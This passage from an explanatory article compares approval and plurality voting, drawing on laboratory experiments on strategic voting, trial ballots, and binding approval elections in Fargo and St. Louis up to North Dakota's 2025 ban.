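| Plurality: all vote for A | 7 or 9 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 155 |
| Approval: equilibrium mixture | 7 | 82% | 17% | Under 1% | 183 |
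| Approval: equilibrium mixture | 9 | 73% | 25% | 2% | 174 |

Both plurality patterns are equilibria. If everyone votes for A, a vote for B is wasted. If everyone follows their own ball and C has 9 votes, one more vote for A matters only when 8 or 9 of the other 11 voters vote for A, which would be strong evidence that A is the right candidate. By the same reasoning, a vote for B matters mainly when B is right. The voter's own ball indicates which case is more likely, so it is best to follow it. No voter gains by switching alone, even though C wins 71 percent of the time and everyone would be better off if they all switched together.

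### Why approving both candidates helps

A ballot for both A and B helps each of them against C and leaves the choice between them to other voters. A voter does better to approve both if everyone else approves only one candidate, because C is then a serious threat. If everyone else approves both, C cannot win and the only contest is between A and B, so the voter does better to approve only the candidate on their own ball. In the equilibrium Bouton and colleagues calculated, each voter approves both with probability 36 percent when C has 7 votes and 70 percent when C has 9.

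They also proved that some approval equilibrium always gives the majority a higher expected payoff than any plurality equilibrium. The proof starts from any plurality equilibrium and lets voters use approval ballots. C has more than half as many votes as there are majority voters, so single votes cannot bring both A and B level with C. A vote can therefore help A or B against C, but it never decides between A and B. A majority voter who also approves the other majority candidate gains an extra chance to defeat C and loses nothing. Because all majority voters have the same payoffs, the others benefit too. The approval strategy that gives the group its highest expected payoff therefore does better than every plurality equilibrium. It must also be an equilibrium, because any voter who could gain by leaving it would raise the whole group's payoff above the maximum.

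The argument also resolves the Burr dilemma for voters like these. Unlike Jefferson's electors in 1800, they would not all approve both candidates, because each could improve the result by revealing their own evidence. The argument depends on their shared goal, so the theorem does not show that approval voting helps a majority whose members want different winners.

An election result may also fail to reflect voters' evidence if voters are too sure of themselves. According to Bouton and colleagues, earlier theoretical work found that approval voting gives the right candidate the largest expected vote in large electorates, provided that enough voters have doubts that further evidence could resolve. Goertz and Maniquet give a counterexample in which approval voting fails to combine the evidence, but many voters in their example have completely ruled out one of the possibilities.

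### The gain in the laboratory

The experiment at the University of Bonn had 36 groups of 12 subjects. Each group held 100 elections under the same rule. In some groups, the evidence was uneven because one jar held eight balls for A and one for B, while the other still held three for A and six for B. The table gives average payoffs in euro cents.

| Evidence | Votes for C | Elections | Plurality | Approval |
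|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 7 | 1–50 | 136.70 | 167.00 |
| Even | 7 | 51–100 | 138.50 | 183.95 |
| Even | 9 | 1–50 | 101.15 | 146.75 |
| Even | 9 | 51–100 | 147.80 | 168.95 |
| Uneven | 7 | 1–50 | 169.85 | 188.90 |
| Uneven | 7 | 51–100 | 171.95 | 192.50 |

Approval voters earned more than plurality voters in every comparison. In the second half of the experiment, their advantage was 33 percent with even evidence and 7 votes for C, 14 percent with 9 votes for C, and 12 percent with uneven evidence. Castanheira De Moura, Bouton and Llorente-Saguer (2016) called these gains "substantial". When C had 7 votes and the evidence was even, experienced approval voters came within about five cents of the 189 cents they could expect if someone who saw every ball chose the winner.

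The plurality groups' behavior depended on the size of the minority. When C had 7 votes and the evidence was even, voters in all six groups kept following their own balls, doing so in about 91 percent of votes throughout. They earned less than the 155 cents they could have averaged by always voting for the same majority candidate. When C had 9 votes, all six groups eventually settled on one candidate, but the fastest did not have a secure majority until the 21st election, and the slowest took until the 83rd. C still won about 10 percent of these elections in the second half.

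The groups coordinated slowly, even though the eventual choice was usually clear early on. Five of the six groups settled on the first candidate to receive more than 6 majority votes, which happened in the first or second election. But as long as most voters followed their own balls, each voter's best strategy was to do the same.

Approval voters responded to the larger minority by approving both candidates more often. In the second half, they did so on 24 percent of ballots when C had 7 votes and 52 percent when C had 9, below the predicted 36 and 70 percent. Bouton and colleagues explain the lower rates better with a different equilibrium, in which some voters always approve both candidates and the others always approve only the one their own ball favors. With 7 votes for C, three voters approve both and nine approve one. At least five of the nine must agree, so some majority candidate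 gets at least 8 votes and C cannot win. In this equilibrium, the right candidate wins 85.5 percent of the time and 25 percent of ballots approve both candidates, close to the 24 percent observed. With 9 votes for C, the same kind of equilibrium predicts 58 percent, somewhat more than the 52 percent observed.

The extra choices on an approval ballot didn't lead to more mistakes. Bouton and colleagues counted a vote as a mistake if it was not a best response in the equilibrium the group had reached. In the second half, with even evidence, mistakes made up 4 percent of approval ballots and 9 percent of plurality ballots when C had 7 votes, and 5 and 11 percent when C had 9. Most approval voters only had to decide whether to add a second candidate, but plurality voters had to work out whether their group was combining its evidence or uniting behind one candidate.

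Some plurality voters corrected for uneven evidence. Balls for A were common in one jar and not rare in the other, so always voting with the ball would have elected A too often. In equilibrium, voters who see a ball for A vote for B about 8.5 percent of the time. In the five groups that continued to use their evidence, these voters did so 8.4 percent of the time in the second half, which made their group more likely to elect the right candidate. The sixth group settled on A.

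## How individual voters choose their ballots

In the Bonn elections, everyone in the majority wanted the same result, so Bouton and colleagues could judge every vote by one standard. When voters want different results, it is harder to tell how someone chose a ballot. A plurality vote for A may come from someone who compared expected payoffs, someone who always votes for their favorite, or someone who always picks the better of the two front-runners. Researchers can tell these voters apart only when the three methods lead to different ballots.

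### Five candidates on a line

Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010) compared these explanations in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, using 734 people in Paris, Lille and Montreal. Most groups had 21 or 63 voters, who chose among five candidates, A to E, at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Voters were spread evenly along the same line, and each earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. C, in the centre, was the Condorcet winner. Each group held four elections in a row under the same rule and saw the totals after each one.

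The researchers tested four predictions about plurality votes. A sincere voter chooses the nearest candidate. A strategic voter chooses the ballot with the highest expected payoff, given roughly correct beliefs about how others are voting. The other two predictions are rules of thumb, in which the voter chooses the nearest of the top two or the top three candidates.

A voter at position 4, for example, earns 18 if B wins, 17 if A wins, 14 if C wins, 10 if D wins and 5 if E wins. Suppose C and D are nearly tied for first and B is third. The sincere and top-three predictions are a vote for B, while the strategic and top-two predictions are a vote for C. The table gives the percentage of plurality votes that matched each prediction.

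| Election | Sincere | Strategic | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68.7 | 53.8 | 49.7 | 67.5 |
| Second | 54.8 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 71.2 |
| Third | 48.7 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Fourth | 44.7 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 66.8 |

Voters mostly voted sincerely at first, then learned to abandon candidates who could not win. In the early elections, many voters at the ends of the line switched only to the nearest moderate candidate, even if that candidate was in third place. Later they voted for a more distant candidate who was one of the two leaders.

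The strategic prediction was the most accurate in the end, but only in close races. It does not single out one ballot when the leader is four or more votes ahead, so in the fourth elections it applied to 263 of the 734 votes. The top-two rule applied to nearly all votes and predicted 80 percent of them correctly. Under plurality, the two methods almost always lead to the same ballot when both apply, so a voter can do well without calculating anything.

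The same people chose strategically less often under a two-round rule, where the top two candidates go on to a run-off and the best strategy is less obvious. For example, a voter at position 7 earns 19 if B wins, 17 if C wins and 13 if D wins. If C reaches the run-off, C will probably win. A run-off between B and D is a toss-up, which earns the voter 16 on average. The voter should therefore help C into the run-off, although B is nearer and has a good chance of getting there. When moderate voters' sincere and strategic choices differed, they made the strategic choice in only 17 of 91 cases under this rule, compared with 79 of 147 under plurality. Van der Straeten and colleagues concluded that people vote strategically when the reasoning is simple and otherwise fall back on rules of thumb or sincere voting. This fits the evidence from other games that people rarely think more than a few steps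 ahead.

### Predicting approval ballots

Six groups of 21 voters then held four approval elections each. Van der Straeten and colleagues predicted their ballots with the leader rule, under which a voter approves every candidate they prefer to the leader, and also approves the leader if they prefer the leader to the runner-up. If C leads and D is second, the voter at position 4 should approve A, B and C. If C leads and B is second, the same voter should approve only A and B.

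The leader rule correctly predicted 87.3 percent of voters' decisions to approve or not approve a candidate. Its accuracy was about the same in all four elections, perhaps because these voters had already voted in eight elections with the same candidates under other rules.

This figure is less impressive than it looks beside the plurality results, because it counts each candidate separately. A plurality prediction that names the wrong candidate is still right about three of the five candidates. Scored by candidate, the strategic predictions for plurality were also about 87 percent right over the four elections. Since voters usually withheld approval, always predicting "not approved" would have been right 63 percent of the time.

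The leader rule also often agrees with sincere voting in Weber's sense (approving every above-average candidate). When C is first and either B or D is second, the two methods agree on about 86 percent of decisions in this electorate. Voters who were sincere in this sense would therefore have seemed almost as strategic as the real voters.

The number of approvals helps to separate the two explanations. Where the leader rule made a clear prediction, it predicted approval in 41 percent of decisions, and voters approved in 37 percent. Voters who were sincere in Weber's sense would have approved candidates more than half the time. The observed rate therefore fits strategic voting better, though it is slightly lower than the leader rule predicted.

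Approval voters almost never approved one candidate while leaving out another they preferred. Each ballot allows ten comparisons between pairs of candidates, and only 1.5 percent of these violated sincerity, against about 25 percent for random ballots. Candidate C won 79 percent of the approval elections, including all 12 in the second half of the series, compared with 49 percent of the plurality elections. The approval voters' extra practice may explain part of that gap.

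### Rules of thumb under approval voting

Voters who approve too few candidates may just be filling in the ballot quickly rather than voting strategically. Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, made it easier to tell which by showing 104 online subjects the votes already cast, how many were still to come, and how much they would be paid if each candidate won.

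In one election, the five candidates were worth 25, 10, 5, 1 and 0 cents to the subject. The 1-cent candidate led with 4 votes, and the others had 3 each. If no other votes were to come, the subject's possible ballots had these values, with ties broken at random.

| Candidates approved | Result | Average value in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 25-cent candidate only | Two-way tie | 13 |
| Best two | Three-way tie | 12 |
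| Best three | Four-way tie | 10.25 |
| All four with a positive value | 1-cent candidate wins | 1 |

When one candidate was to win, only 14.7 percent of ballots in this election contained the expensive mistake of approving all four candidates with a positive value. In this election and a similar one, 57.9 percent of ballots approved two or three candidates, which usually cost the voter a cent or two.

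Across all single-winner elections, only 25.6 percent of ballots had the highest possible expected value. About a third approved every candidate with a positive value, and half approved just the best one, two or three of those candidates. A ballot for the best few is sincere by the usual definition, even if the voter approved too many or too few candidates. Voters can therefore have high rates of sincerity under approval voting without being skilled at choosing their ballots.

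Larger stakes did not always help. In another election, subjects would lose a dollar if one of the leading candidates won. With three votes still to come, the best ballot approved all four other candidates, including one worth nothing, to keep that candidate from winning. Only 17.3 percent of subjects cast it. *Incentivized choice in large-scale voting experiments* (2023) tested the effect of stakes with a representative sample of 1,240 Dutch people. The winning party received a donation to its campaign funds, but this did not seem to change how people voted.

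The simplest rule of thumb is to approve only one candidate. *Sophisticated Approval Voting, Ignorance Priors, and Plurality Heuristics* (2007) distinguishes two versions. A sincere voter approves only their favourite, while a strategic voter approves only whichever of the two front-runners they prefer. In an analysis of seven real approval elections, a substantial number of voters sincerely approved a single candidate, which the analysis treats as a way of simplifying the decision. Some of these voters may have carried over a habit from plurality voting, but the ballots alone are not enough to establish this.

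Approving only one's favourite can thus look like strategic truncation even when the voter has not thought about the result. Some of the Iowa majority voters who did this were probably trying to beat the other majority candidate, and others may have been treating the ballot like a plurality ballot. Either way, they put the majority at the same risk of losing to Blue.

People can get better at strategic voting with practice. In the long series of elections at Bonn, Castanheira De Moura and colleagues found that both individual votes and group results matched the predictions for strategic voters. Scheuerman and colleagues' subjects, by contrast, voted in a series of unrelated elections and had little chance to learn from any one of them.

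### Voting against the clock

If strategic voting takes effort, people in a hurry should do less of it. *The framing of elections* (Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra, 2025) describes approval voting as more robust than plurality to psychological influences, including time pressure. The evidence on time pressure comes from an earlier experiment that Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani ran at the University of Cologne.

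In that experiment, groups of six chose among four options, and everyone could see what each option would pay every voter. The analysis covered 115 people. Each voted on the same preferences under both rules, with and without time pressure, and learned no results until the end. In the rounds with time pressure, voters started with a bonus of 30 units, worth 3.60 euros, and lost one unit per second. At the end, a random draw picked one of these rounds for payment.

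| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere plurality ballots | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| Sincere approval ballots | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| Options approved per approval ballot | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Average seconds to vote, plurality | 16.6 | 5.7 |
| Average seconds to vote, approval | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Time pressure made plurality votes more sincere (p = 0.006) but had no detectable effect on sincerity under approval voting (p = 0.92). The difference between these two effects was only just significant (p = 0.043). Among people who cast both sincere and insincere plurality votes without time pressure, the insincere votes took longer (21.4 seconds versus 18.7). Both findings suggest that people have to think before they vote for someone other than their favourite.

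Approval ballots were sincere more often than plurality ballots throughout, as in Granic's elections. As in Iowa, random voting does not explain the difference, because a random ballot would be sincere about a quarter of the time under either rule.

The two researchers saw the stable approval results as a sign that approval voting is easier for voters and gives them little reason to vote strategically. But their measure of sincerity cannot detect truncation, because voters could add or drop their second choice every time the race changed and still score 100 percent sincere.

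Voters approved fewer options on approval ballots when they were under time pressure. The drop was small, about one approval for every seven ballots, but statistically significant (p = 0.0001). If voters normally truncated their ballots after careful thought, and time pressure stopped them from doing so, they should have approved more options. Hurried voters may not have thought of approving a second choice as insurance against a worse result, or they may have avoided extra clicks because each one took time and therefore cost them money.

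People took slightly longer on approval ballots than on plurality ballots when they were free to do so, though part of the extra time may have gone into marking more options. The experiment supports the claim that approval voters seldom need to abandon their favourites, but it does not establish that they have no use for strategy or that their decisions take less effort.

Some votes may also have looked insincere because voters cared about other people's payoffs. To check this, the researchers asked people to rank the options as if they alone would decide. People put their highest-paying option first 85 percent of the time. Measured against these rankings, sincerity under plurality rose from 63.5 to 69.1 percent with time pressure, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.054). Sincerity under approval voting again showed no clear change.

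### Cooperators and competitors

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the description of an election affects how much people care about fairness, in an experiment with 144 people in Castelló de la Plana, Spain. The groups differed only in their instructions, which called the voters "cooperators" in half of the groups and "competitors" in the other half.

Each group of six voters had three pairs, and payoffs could differ between pairs. In one set of elections, an equal option paid every voter 60 units. An efficient option paid each voter in one pair 80 and everyone else 55, which gave it the largest total. The other two options each paid one pair well and the rest poorly. The table gives percentages for this set of elections. Its last row comes from the study's regression estimates.

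| | Cooperators | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality votes for the equal option | 37 | 32 |
| Plurality votes for the efficient option | 25 | 30 |
| Plurality elections the equal option won | 81 | 56 |
| Approval voters who approved the equal option | 79 | 76 |
| Approval voters who approved the efficient option | 46 | 47 |
| Approval elections the equal option won | 97 | 97 |

Changing one word changed the winner of many plurality elections but hardly any approval elections. In a second set of elections, the efficient option was better than the equal one for two of the three pairs. The equal option won 19 percent of these plurality elections among cooperators and 6 percent among competitors. It won about 14 percent of the approval elections in both groups.

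Approval voting may have protected the result without making individual voters less sensitive to the wording. In the second set, the share of people who approved the equal option fell from 43 percent among cooperators to 35 percent among competitors, a larger drop than in either set of plurality votes. These differences were not statistically significant. In the first set, the equal option was far enough ahead under approval voting to stay ahead despite a modest loss of support, while under plurality a five-point shift was enough to erase most of its lead.

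Alós-Ferrer and colleagues traced the plurality effect mainly to the voters who earned most from the efficient option. In the first set, 34 percent of these voters chose the equal option as cooperators and 21 percent as competitors. The researchers suggest that people become more selfish in a competitive setting if they can tell themselves that their choice also serves the common good. That is plausible, but the researchers estimated the effect separately for each kind of voter, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that it differed between them. People may also have expected "cooperators" to support the equal option and voted for it because it looked likely to win.

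### Selfish, equal and efficient options

The three experiments in *Voting for Compromises* offer a larger test of fairness. The first had 180 people in groups of six, the second 3,240 people in groups of 30, and the third 2,400 people in two electorates of 1,200. Each electorate had three camps, and each camp had a selfish option that paid its members 95 units and everyone else 45 or 55. Voters also had one or two compromise options. The equal compromise paid everyone 65. The efficient compromise paid more in total, and in the elections described below it paid two camps 90 and 80 and the third only 40.

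The table gives the percentage of elections that a selfish option won.

| Compromises available | Electorate | Plurality | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 voters | 61 | 26 |
| Efficient | 6 voters | 67 | 45 |
| Both | 6 voters | 54 | 19 |
| Both | 30 voters, camps of equal size | 66 | 2 |
| Both | 30 voters, camps of 8, 9 and 13 | 93 | 24 |

When both compromises were available in the groups of six, approval voters elected the efficient one 58 percent of the time. In other elections, the efficient option paid one camp 90 but paid the other two camps slightly less than the equal option did. Approval voters then elected the equal option 58 percent of the time, while selfish options won 70 percent of the plurality elections. In both electorates of 1,200, a selfish option again won under plurality and a compromise under approval voting, even though a single vote was very unlikely to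 matter.

A selfish option can give the group a larger total payoff than a compromise. With camps of 8, 9 and 13, the largest camp's own option gave the electorate a total of 2,080 units, against 1,960 for the efficient compromise and 1,950 for the equal one. Plurality would have elected the largest camp's option if all voters had been sincere. Plurality's record in that row is poor if the aim is compromise, but not if the aim is the largest total payoff.

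Voters also changed their plurality votes according to what they thought could win. In the groups of six, people who gained from the efficient option gave it 37.5 percent of their plurality votes when two camps gained from it, but only 20 percent when only their own camp did. Under approval voting, they gave it about 38 percent of their approvals in both cases.

Approval voters did not need to be especially fair-minded to elect these compromises. In the first two experiments, people also ranked the options by what they would choose if they alone could decide. In the groups of six, only 11 to 13 percent ever ranked the equal option above the one that paid them most, and 10 to 17 percent ever ranked the efficient option above it. Yet the equal option received 28 percent of plurality votes when it was the only compromise, so most of those votes probably came from people who preferred their own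 camp's option but thought it would lose.

The same people voted under both rules, and in the groups of six, 86 to 92 percent of plurality votes went to an option the voter also approved under approval voting. Their motives seem to have changed much less than the results did. Under plurality, a selfish voter who wants to avoid the worst outcome has to judge when their favourite cannot win and which compromise others will support. Under approval voting, the same person can approve a compromise as well as their favourite, so the group depends less on how well its members predict each other, although enough of them must still make the effort to approve a second option.

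## How far laboratory results carry over to real elections

In the laboratory, experimenters decide who the candidates are, what each result is worth to each voter and how much the voters know, so they can say which candidate ought to have won. Researchers don't have this control in real elections. Some of the differences between the laboratory and real elections should help plurality, and others approval voting.

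### What changes outside the laboratory

One ballot quite often decides who wins in a group of seven or fourteen but almost never in a city, so city voters lose very little by ignoring strategy. Under plurality, this should lead to more votes for favourites who cannot win, and so to more divided majorities. Approval voters should truncate less, though they may also make less effort to find a second candidate worth approving. On balance, plurality should compare less well with approval voting in larger electorates, but perhaps not by much, since *Voting for Compromises* found similar patterns with 1,200 voters and with six.

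Laboratory groups also get practice. The Iowa groups learned to defeat Blue under plurality by voting on the same candidates eight times in a row, whereas real elections are often years apart. Granic, who used the same design, defended it by arguing that parties outlast their candidates, so voters can treat successive elections as one series. Voters in a nonpartisan race with new candidates are more like the Iowa groups in the first election of a series, when plurality did worst.

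Unlike laboratory subjects, real voters are not paid according to who wins, and some want to show support for a candidate whatever the result. Approval voting lets them do this and still help choose between the front-runners, which should count in its favour. But many subjects also knew from the payoff tables exactly how good their second choice was, whereas a real voter may know one candidate well and the others hardly at all. If most voters approve only their favourite for that reason, approval voting will elect the same candidate as sincere plurality voting.

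The Iowa polls covered every voter, and everyone in a group saw the same totals. Real polls have sampling error, and different people see different polls. Both problems make it harder for plurality voters to agree on a challenger, but they should do less harm under approval voting, where a divided majority can approve both of its candidates. Granic adds that media attention and campaign money go to the candidates people expect to do well. Under plurality, a candidate with broad second-choice support may therefore never become known to the public.

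Parties are likely to make plurality work better in real elections than it does in the laboratory. They can tell supporters to abandon a hopeless candidate, and a candidate who expects to split the vote can decide not to stand. Either step can unite a majority behind one candidate before anyone votes. The experiments had no parties and a fixed list of candidates, so they probably overstate plurality's failures where parties are strong. Under approval voting, however, party organisers may ask their supporters to approve only one candidate, which brings back the Burr dilemma.

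### Trial ballots alongside official elections

Researchers can study real preferences by asking voters to fill in a second, unofficial ballot. *An Experiment in Approval Voting* (Fishburn and Little, 1988) describes the 1985 election of The Institute of Management Sciences, a learned society, in which members received a trial approval ballot along with their official plurality ballot. Two contests had three candidates for one office, and a third had five candidates for two positions.

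In two of the three contests, the approval ballots would have produced a different winner from plurality voting, one with broader support among the members. Neither contest was a textbook case of a divided majority, so the rules can disagree in situations that the divided-majority experiments don't cover, although three contests in one society are too few to show how often. The members' approvals roughly matched the best strategy in theory for voters who want their ballots to have the most effect.

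Granic summarises two later trials in national elections. One accompanied the first round of the 2002 French presidential election, in which Jean-Marie Le Pen came second with about 17 percent of the official vote and François Bayrou came fourth with about 7 percent. On the trial ballots, about as many people approved of Bayrou as of Le Pen.

The other trial took place in the German district of Konstanz in 2009, alongside the plurality contest for the district's seat in the federal parliament. The approval winner had the support of more than half the voters in the trial but came third in the official count.

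These trials are a better test of how widely voters like each candidate than of manipulation, because an unofficial ballot cannot elect anyone. Voters have no strategic reason to withhold approval from a second choice, and candidates have no reason to campaign for single approvals. The official plurality ballots do count, so the trials probably compare partly strategic plurality votes with mostly sincere approval votes. If the Konstanz approval ballots had been binding, polls might have shown the eventual approval winner in the lead, and supporters of close rivals would then have had a reason to withhold approval from that candidate.

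Voters also have little scope for manipulation when they don't know who the front-runners are. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier 2011) describes a vote in which 22 participants in a workshop on voting procedures used approval voting to choose the best of 18 rules for electing a town's mayor. They had little time to plan, and there were no obvious favourites. Only two participants approved just one rule, and the average was 3.55 approvals per voter. Approval voting won with 15 approvals, and plurality got none. Laslier judged most of the ballots to be sincere and thought the vote worth repeating now that everyone knew the result.

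### Binding elections in Fargo and St. Louis

Two American cities have used approval voting in binding public elections. Fargo used it from 2020 to 2024 to elect its mayor and city commissioners in a single round. St. Louis uses it in primaries, and the top two candidates advance to a general election.

| Election | Candidates | Places to fill | Approvals per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, 2020 | 7 | 2 | 1.8 |
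| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1.37 |
| Fargo commission, 2022 | 15 | 2 | 2.90 |
| St. Louis mayoral primary, 2021 | 4 | 2 | 1.56 |
| St. Louis mayoral primary, 2025 | 4 | 2 | 1.40 |
| St. Louis comptroller primary, 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1.23 |
| St. Louis Ward 11 primary, 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1.13 |

The Fargo averages come from Raleigh (2020), *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election*, and Hamlin (2022), *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly*, both written for the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting. The St. Louis figures come from the approval.vote reports *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021), *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025) and *St. Louis, MO Alderman* (2025).

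Many published approval figures for Fargo are too high. Institute H21's *Approval voting in Fargo* (2024) explains that officials failed to publish the results correctly in 2020 and 2022, and wrong estimates spread. For the 2022 mayoral race, approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) gives 15,090 ballots, an average of 1.6 approvals per ballot and 65 percent support for the winner, Tim Mahoney. The corrected average of 1.37 implies about 17,500 ballots and about 56 percent support. The Center for Election Science revised its articles to use the corrected ballot counts, even though these make approval voting look like a smaller change.

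In 2020, the two winning commissioners had the approval of 44 and 42 percent of voters. Raleigh reports that voters cast an average of 1.6 votes in the 2018 commission election, when each could vote for up to two candidates. Removing the limit therefore raised the average by only about 0.2 votes.

Voters in the mayoral race approved an average of 1.37 of the seven candidates, so at least 63 percent must have approved only one, assuming that no ballots were blank. In the 2025 St. Louis mayoral primary, 67.2 percent of voters approved only one candidate. Voters in both St. Louis mayoral primaries also approved fewer candidates on average than people in the Cologne experiment, although there were four options in each case.

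Approval voting can elect a compromise candidate only if enough voters approve more than just their favourite. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) examines a race for Congress between one Democrat, Mary Peltola, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Peltola won under a ranked-ballot system, although Begich was the Condorcet winner. If everyone had approved only their favourite, Peltola would have won under approval voting too. Based on data from Fargo and St. Louis, the paper concludes that she probably would have won under approval voting.

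### Truncation, sincerity or habit

As in the laboratory, a ballot for one candidate may be strategic, sincere or a matter of habit. Fargo voters had a particular reason to stick to their habits. MPR News reported in *Vote for everyone you like* (2022) that the same ballot included school board and park board races that did not use approval voting.

Some candidates encouraged truncation. Smith (2022), in *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV*, quotes an article by the critic Steven Hill that collected their remarks. Mahoney said he would bet that every candidate was telling people to "just vote once". A rival, Shannon Roers Jones, said it would be important to tell people that the most effective way to elect their candidate was to vote for nobody else. But Hamlin relays a campaigner's report that some canvassers handed out information about more than one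 candidate.

Surveys suggest that truncation was common but not the main reason for single approvals. In a poll about Fargo's 2020 election, 30 percent of those who had approved only one candidate gave strategic reasons, while 57 percent said their ballot reflected their sincere opinion. Hill cites another survey in which 24 percent of voters said they had approved only one candidate because they feared hurting their favourite. These percentages are rough because people may not remember or admit why they voted a certain way.

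Raleigh reports that in a survey of 505 likely voters in Fargo during the week before election day in 2020, 69 percent felt they could vote for their favourite without worrying about whether that candidate could win. This agrees with the theory that approval voters need not abandon their favourite, but the Center for Election Science helped conduct the poll, and there was no matching poll under plurality.

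Smith, who supports approval voting, argued that Fargo's voters had chosen their ballots well. Smith calculated that if two or three candidates had a real chance of winning, good strategy would lead to between 1.4 and 1.9 approvals per ballot. The average reported at the time was 1.59, but the corrected average falls just below that range. In any case, an average does not show whether the voters who approved a second candidate were the ones who had a strategic reason to do so.

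The 2025 St. Louis records allow a closer look, because they show which candidates people approved together.

| Candidate | Voters who approved the candidate | Share of these who approved nobody else |
|---|---|---|
| Cara Spencer | 68% | 61% |
| Tishaura Jones | 33% | 58% |
| Michael Butler | 25% | 16% |
| Andrew Jones | 14% | 17% |

This is roughly what strategic voting would produce, because voters whose favourite is trailing have a reason to approve a front-runner as well, while a front-runner's supporters have less reason to approve anyone else. About 84 percent of voters approved exactly one of the two leading candidates, as the leader rule would recommend if the primary had a single winner.

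But the ballots don't show which candidate each voter liked most. Many of Butler's approvals may have come from Spencer's supporters, who would then be counted among the Butler voters who approved more than one candidate. Sincere voters who liked only one of the leading candidates would also have approved exactly one of them. And because two candidates advanced, a strategic voter who was sure that Spencer would be one of them should have considered the race for second place, to which the leader rule doesn't apply. The records are therefore compatible with widespread strategic voting but don't establish it.

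### The legal position in 2026

The North Dakota legislature first voted to ban approval voting in 2023, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed the bill as an overreach by the state. According to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026), the sponsor, Ben Koppelman, objected that approval voting elects candidates who "pander to the middle". The laboratory results suggest that approval voting can favour compromise candidates, so the dispute is partly about whether elections should do so.

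A second bill, *House Bill No. 1297* (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2025), prohibits approval and ranked-choice voting in elections for any local, state or federal office and voids conflicting city ordinances. It passed the House 75 to 16 and the Senate 38 to 8, and Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it in April 2025 (Marshall Independent, *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system*, 2025).

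Missouri amended its constitution in 2024 to limit each voter to one vote per open seat. Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 7, Require Citizenship to Vote and Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting Amendment* notes an exemption for nonpartisan city voting systems already in effect that November, such as the one in St. Louis. The city held its 2025 approval primaries under this exemption.

Fargo held its first plurality election since the ban in June 2026, with five candidates for mayor. MPR News described two of them as broadly conservative, two as liberal and one as moderate. The political scientist Andrew Eggers warned that someone with little support could win and said that parties should have narrowed the field beforehand. The office is officially nonpartisan, however. Seven people ran for the commission in 2020 and 15 in 2022, both under approval voting, and eight ran in 2026 under plurality,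 so these figures don't show a simple effect of the voting rule on the number of candidates.

*North Dakota Election Results* gives Josh Boschee 46.7 percent, Michelle Turnberg 27.7 percent and the other three candidates a combined 25.6 percent. Assuming that Boschee's and Turnberg's own voters were sincere, about 87 percent of the people who voted for the other three would have had to prefer Turnberg to Boschee for a majority of all voters to prefer her. The official count does not record which of the two those people preferred.
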